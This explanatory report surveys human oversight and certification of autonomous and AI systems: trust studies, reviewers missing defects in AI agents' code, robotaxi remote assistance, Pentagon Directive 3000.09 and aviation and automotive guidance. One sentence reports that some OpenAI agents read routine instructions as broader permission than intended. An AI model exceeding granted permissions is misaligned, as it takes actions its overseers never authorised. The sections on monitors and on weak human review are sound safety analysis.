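An operator has calibrated trust if she relies on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but what people say about a machine may differ from how they use it. A useful test counts separately how often operators accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because the total number of answers they accept can hide both errors. Suppose a robot's detector is right in 80 of 100 doubtful cases, and an operator accepts its answer in 80 cases picked at random. On average, she accepts 16 of its 20 mistakes and rejects 16 of its 80 correct answers.

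Auto GCAS, which pulls up a fighter that is about to hit the ground, gave Air Force researchers an unusual chance to study trust outside a laboratory when it entered service. Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 fighter pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016). Trust varied with the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system and the situation. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots and found that most trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware.

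The interviews also suggested that a cockpit cue showing that the system is about to act could change how pilots fly. For instance, a pilot might treat the cue as a limit to fly up to. Both studies measured what pilots said. Pilots also have little to do in an emergency because Auto GCAS acts by itself, so it is a poor guide to machines whose advice a person has to accept or reject case by case.

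Designers often try to calibrate trust by displaying more of the machine's reasoning. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions, and a program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each. In each set of eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made the program's first choice wrong three times. One display showed only the plans, a second added the program's reasons, and a third also included its predictions and their uncertainty. Participants performed better with the fuller displays, trusted the program more, and took no longer to decide.

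Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The results may differ because people in the vehicle experiment had information that the program lacked, and the display helped them see where it mattered.

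### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared these using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

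People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

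| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

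Other researchers have questioned how far the result extends. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) noted that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the AI. Where participants saw explanations but not outcomes, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where they saw both, it tended to do better (g = 0.3), though this estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

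In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the original team of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone extended the work to generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. AI again helped people (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by slightly more than before (g = −0.35). Newer AI does not seem to have removed the problem, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this second comparison, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. Results were better where people and AI did separate parts of a task.

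These experiments mostly measure average performance, whereas a safety operator's job is to prevent rare disasters. An operator who wrongly overrules the delivery robot a hundred times and once saves a child would look useless if judged by average accuracy. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person who is worse than the machine at the task can tell when the machine is wrong.

### Three ways to involve a person

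A person can sit ready to take over, answer a machine's questions from a distance, or supervise many machines at once.

| Arrangement | Example | Time to respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to take over | Uber's test driver | 2 to 4 seconds in Tempe | Attention fades when nothing happens |
| Remote helper | Waymo's remote assistants | Longer, if the machine can safely wait | Knows only what the machine sends; requests can pile up |
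| Supervisor of many | One operator directing a swarm | Depends on how long each machine can manage alone | Can't follow each machine; several may fail together |

Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. By that standard, a driver ready to take over is a weak main defence on a city street, though still useful as an extra one.

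Remote help avoids the problem of vigilance because the machine initiates the call. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so each assistant on duty covers about 340 miles of driving every hour. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines. The assistants give advice and don't steer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but by February they had done so only in training.

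A remote helper can answer quickly but wrongly, as happened with the school bus in Austin. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies, and all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because of a federal investigation of a Waymo incident. Network delays differed between companies, which appear to set their own limits on how much delay is safe. The office argues that cars with nobody on board need much stricter safeguards for remote help than cars that still carry a driver.

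For a supervisor of many machines, robotics researchers estimate the maximum number with a formula:

number of machines = (time a machine can run unattended / time it takes to help it) + 1

If the delivery robot runs for nine minutes on average before it needs one minute of help, one person can supervise ten. The formula assumes that the robots take turns needing help. If they need it at random times and for random lengths of time, a robot in a group of ten waits about two minutes on average for the supervisor. With five robots, the wait falls to about half a minute. A two-minute wait may be acceptable for a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp, but not for one in the middle of a road. Even these figures assume that the robots get into trouble independently, which they don't in a storm or a power cut.

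### Reviewing the work of software agents

Software agents, which do tasks such as writing code or searching websites, raise the same difficulties, but a person often sees only the finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

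*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch and fix defects in code written by an AI agent. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short programming tasks, with the agent writing the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a planted defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed just 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result.

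Participants seldom realized that they had missed the hidden defect. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them their results. That fits Berger's argument about feedback, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

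Better displays have so far helped people check an agent's work faster, but not much more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than with the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

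These are small studies of short tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking exercises or has no data. Professionals reviewing their own company's code may well do better. But real agents can work for hours and change many files, which gives a reviewer far more to check than one function. The reviewer also has to judge whether the agent was allowed to do what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission than anyone intended.

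### When oversight is only nominal

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for keeping people involved while an agent works. Nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, some actions are costly or irreversible, and reviewers who see only the output miss errors. In the browser study, the agent also could not have checked its work against a fixed goal, because users changed their minds along the way about what counted as a correct result. Some laws and military rules also require human judgment.

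But a person can be present without having much effect. Suppose an agent makes a serious hidden mistake in one task out of 200, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each task and catches 39% of the mistakes. The company then pays for about 43 hours of review per mistake caught. The real figure would probably be higher, because people become less watchful when errors are rare, and the participants in the programming experiment met a hidden defect in every third task. A manager who wants to save money will be tempted to cut the review to one minute per task while still having the reviewer sign off on the work.

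The person who signs still gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest, because they absorb responsibility for a system they barely control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The evidence supports human oversight when the person has time, knows something the machine doesn't, and finds out afterwards whether she was right. There is little evidence that a reviewer is a safeguard merely because she has to approve each result. Companies could test their reviewers by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine that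 seems to fail more often, so a company would have to tell reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted. This would also give them the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

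## What official test and certification guidance asks for, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon first required human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons in November 2012, two and a half years before the working group published its four problems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or accidental attacks. Its list of possible causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and "human-machine interaction failures".

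Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once activated. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". A person need not approve each shot, and a commander might exercise that judgment earlier by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

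The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2023. An official told Breaking Defense that this was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

### Testing and retesting under the directive

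Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches troops. Its makers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including for unexpected emergent behaviour. If it uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data.

If a system changes after its first operational tests, it needs more testing to make sure the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new "operating states" and test each one. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need another operational test.

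This suits hand-written software better than a learned component. Suppose the delivery robot's three operating states are driving, waiting and unlocking its hatch. Retraining its detector could make the robot brake later without adding a state or changing the rules for moving between states. The directive would still require testing, as it does for any change, but its list of states wouldn't help testers decide how much testing to do.

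The directive does not ban in-service learning but, read literally, it would require new tests whenever a weapon changed its own weights, which is impractical if that happens every second. The requirement for rapid reprogramming instead fits an arrangement in which engineers retrain the weapon and issue a new version.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version seems to have become public by early December.

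*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. People tend to apply the current definition only to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike may come from a program elsewhere. Such a program could make a human operator's approval a formality.

A provision before the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's requirements, and why. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee backed rules emphasising human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

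### The 2025 guidebook

The directive sets goals for testers but gives them few methods. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers 29 methods for two overarching challenges and 13 specific ones. The guidebook is advisory and does not claim that its methods are sufficient.

The table sets its challenges beside the four problems of 2015.

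| 2015 problem | Closest challenges in the guidebook |
|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Test adequacy and coverage; black box components |
| Unpredictable environments | Mission evolution; testing the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting |
| Emergent behaviour | Integration and interoperability |
| Human-machine interaction | Human-autonomy teaming |
| Not among the four | Testing as a continuum; requirements; infrastructure; personnel; exploitable vulnerabilities; safety; ethics; data; dynamic learning |

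All four problems still appear in some form, although emergent behaviour no longer has its own entry. The working group had already included requirements and infrastructure among its six gaps in 2015. Vulnerabilities and data are more significant additions, because the 2015 strategy had no separate entries for deceptive inputs or faulty training data.

The guidebook calls in-service learning "dynamic learning" and describes it as "not yet widespread". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would have to notice this barely visible change and then work out what the vehicle would do on other brown ground. Any test result would be only a "snapshot", because the system keeps changing.

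The guidebook also warns against too much caution. Excessive testing could delay a useful learning system, and an enemy might exploit a weapon that responds predictably because it can't learn. These are reasonable military concerns, but the guidebook gives testers no threshold for when they have enough evidence to accept the risk.

Four of its methods show how far official advice has moved towards the working group's goals.

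**Run-time assurance**, in which a simple monitor limits a complex controller, is listed as a remedy for 12 of the 15 challenges, including black box components and dynamic learning. Formal verification is not listed for either of those two, which is consistent with how little anyone can yet prove about large neural networks.

**Continuous testing** means testing each version as engineers produce it, instead of waiting for a few large trials. The guidebook says some systems will change weekly or daily. If 20 delivery robots each meet 500 people a day, they need three days to reach 30,000 encounters. That is fast enough to test a weekly update, but a daily one would need simulation or a smaller test.

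**Cognitive instrumentation** means recording what happens inside the system as it makes a decision. For the delivery robot, a log might show how it classified an object, where it predicted the object would go and which routes it rejected. Investigators of the Tempe crash could see from such records that Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, but these records don't explain why a network chose a label.

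**Task-based certification** approves a machine for one task at a time. Researchers for the Community of Interest had studied it by 2015. The guidebook recommends it for human-autonomy teaming because an operator can more easily remember which tasks a machine has passed than how it works. The guidebook doesn't recommend it for dynamic learning, presumably because a machine may later lose the ability to do a task it has passed.

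The guidance changed most in how it treats operators. None of the working group's five goals directly addressed them, whereas the guidebook lists 17 methods that can help testers assess how people and machines work together. The guidebook still calls the available human-factors solutions "immature" for military autonomy. In missile defence, for example, an operator may have too little time to review a decision, and may trust the system blindly or not at all.

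### Who does the testing

The Defense Science Board, a committee of Pentagon advisers, called for continuous testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). It found that the Pentagon tied testing too closely to the formal stages of buying a weapon, although people learn much about a weapon later, when troops train with it. The Board examined AI, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and concluded that test methods have to mature alongside each technology. It also wanted better test ranges and a trained workforce.

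Pentagon test policy has been slow to change. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's auditors at GAO, compared the Pentagon's policies with the iterative methods of leading companies and made 13 recommendations for bringing the policies closer to those methods.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to cut its independent test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The services run most operational tests themselves, and this office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. Hegseth said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year.

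The office's oversight was already limited. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), it received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Many of these programmes may involve little autonomy, and the services still test those the office doesn't oversee. But continuous testing requires more work from testers, and a smaller office will find it harder to check that work.

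Officials told congressional auditors that military AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the auditors' October report on these projects.

### Building an assurance case

The guidebook recommends assurance cases for 13 of its 15 challenges, more than almost any other method. An assurance case divides a claim about safety into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It must also include an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

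Suppose the delivery robot's makers claim that it will hit a person in fewer than one in a million encounters. They might support this with three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The learned controller fails to stop for a person in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. | 30,000 test encounters without a failure |
| B. When the controller fails, a separate monitor with a laser rangefinder stops the robot in at least 99 of 100 cases. | 300 staged controller failures, all of which the monitor caught |
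| C. The controller and the monitor fail independently. | Separate sensors, processors and power supplies |

By the formula for failure-free tests, A and B each hold with 95% confidence. If C is also true, the makers can multiply the two rates:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Each of the two statistical bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the makers can be at least 90% confident in the result.

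A reviewer then finds that engineers retrained the controller after the first 24,000 encounters. Only 6,000 encounters tested the version on sale, which supports a failure rate of one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. The combined rate rises to one in 200,000, and the main claim no longer follows. At that rate, a robot that meets 500 people a day would have one collision in 13 months instead of one in five and a half years.

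Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. This one shows that the test results, though all genuine, don't support the claim. It doesn't show that the robot is dangerous. A different defeater, for C, might be that thick fog can blind a camera and a laser rangefinder at the same time.

The makers could answer the first doubt by running 24,000 more encounters, improving the monitor or making a weaker claim. But if the robot learned in service, its evidence for A would no longer be valid whenever its weights changed, and the case would have to rest on the monitor. The makers would need about three million staged failures to show by testing alone that the monitor fails less than once in a million times. So an assurance case for a learning machine usually needs a proof about a part that doesn't learn, such as the monitor.

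### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may give less attention to contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to start by asking how the system could cause harm.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably after fuel touched a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had finished it the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had treated it as a paperwork exercise. They assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

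Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them with the people who operate the aircraft, and concentrate on the main risks. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University later proposed organising the whole argument around doubts. If reviewers list 20 reasons why a claim might be false and the makers eliminate 17, the safety case would show a score of 17 out of 20 and list the remaining three. The score is not a probability, because one remaining doubt might matter more than all the others.

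This is a good reply to the complaint that an assurance case contains only favourable evidence. It doesn't help with doubts that nobody raises, and the makers have little incentive to raise them. The method therefore depends on independent reviewers with enough time and access to find problems such as the retrained controller. Other certification methods need them too, but an assurance case gives its authors more freedom to choose the argument, so a weak review can do more harm.

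### Aircraft

Civil aviation authorities have been more cautious than the Pentagon about systems that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2021 and expanded it in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them. It applies only to models that finish training before approval, so it excludes those that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this guidance.

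EASA's main idea is "learning assurance", in which engineers trace a network's training data to requirements because they can't trace its weights. They must define the conditions in which the network will work and show that the training data represent those conditions. They then test the trained network on separate data, and check it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion may change its outputs.

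The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap takes up components in a similar order, starting with those that stop learning before use and leaving those that learn in operation for later. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so following it doesn't earn approval.

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a common process, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. An aircraft maker could use it to prepare the same evidence for US and European authorities. Its first version focuses on supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and requires training to end before the network enters service.

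### Driverless cars

Road authorities rely more on the maker's own argument. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, asks for a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its use. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, which should make it harder for the maker to overlook unfavourable evidence. It sets no required mileage or crash rate. It doesn't rule out learning after deployment, but the maker has to show that the changes won't compromise safety.

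US federal law doesn't require such a safety case. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can demand a recall if it finds a defect, as with Waymo's school-bus and flood problems. Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. A company that writes both the argument and the standard for accepting it has a conflict of interest, though the public crash data provide some outside check.

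The European Union requires advance approval for fully automated vehicles. Under a 2022 regulation, makers must document their safety concept and safety management, and the authorities audit the documents and test the vehicle. Makers must also report on the vehicle's safety in service.

| Guidance | Status | In-service learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | In force; update ordered in June 2026 | Not banned, but changes require testing |
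| EASA guidance | Guidance since 2021; formal specifications proposed in 2025 | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Plan for developing methods | Left for later |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | In development since 2019 | Excluded from the first version |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Possible if the safety case covers it |

### Whether anyone has certified a learned component

Many cars use trained networks to recognise pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, and European authorities routinely approve these cars. They test the braking by driving the car towards a dummy and measuring how much it slows down. Approval covers the car's behaviour in these tests, and nobody has to show that the network recognises pedestrians in general. A driver also remains responsible for the car.

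No aviation authority appears to have certified a neural network for a function whose failure could destroy an airliner. The closest case is probably ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A program calculated the systems' advice in advance by comparing the likely results of each manoeuvre, then stored it in large, fixed tables. Engineers can inspect any entry. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 were an experimental attempt to compress such tables, which were too large for the memory of some aircraft computers.
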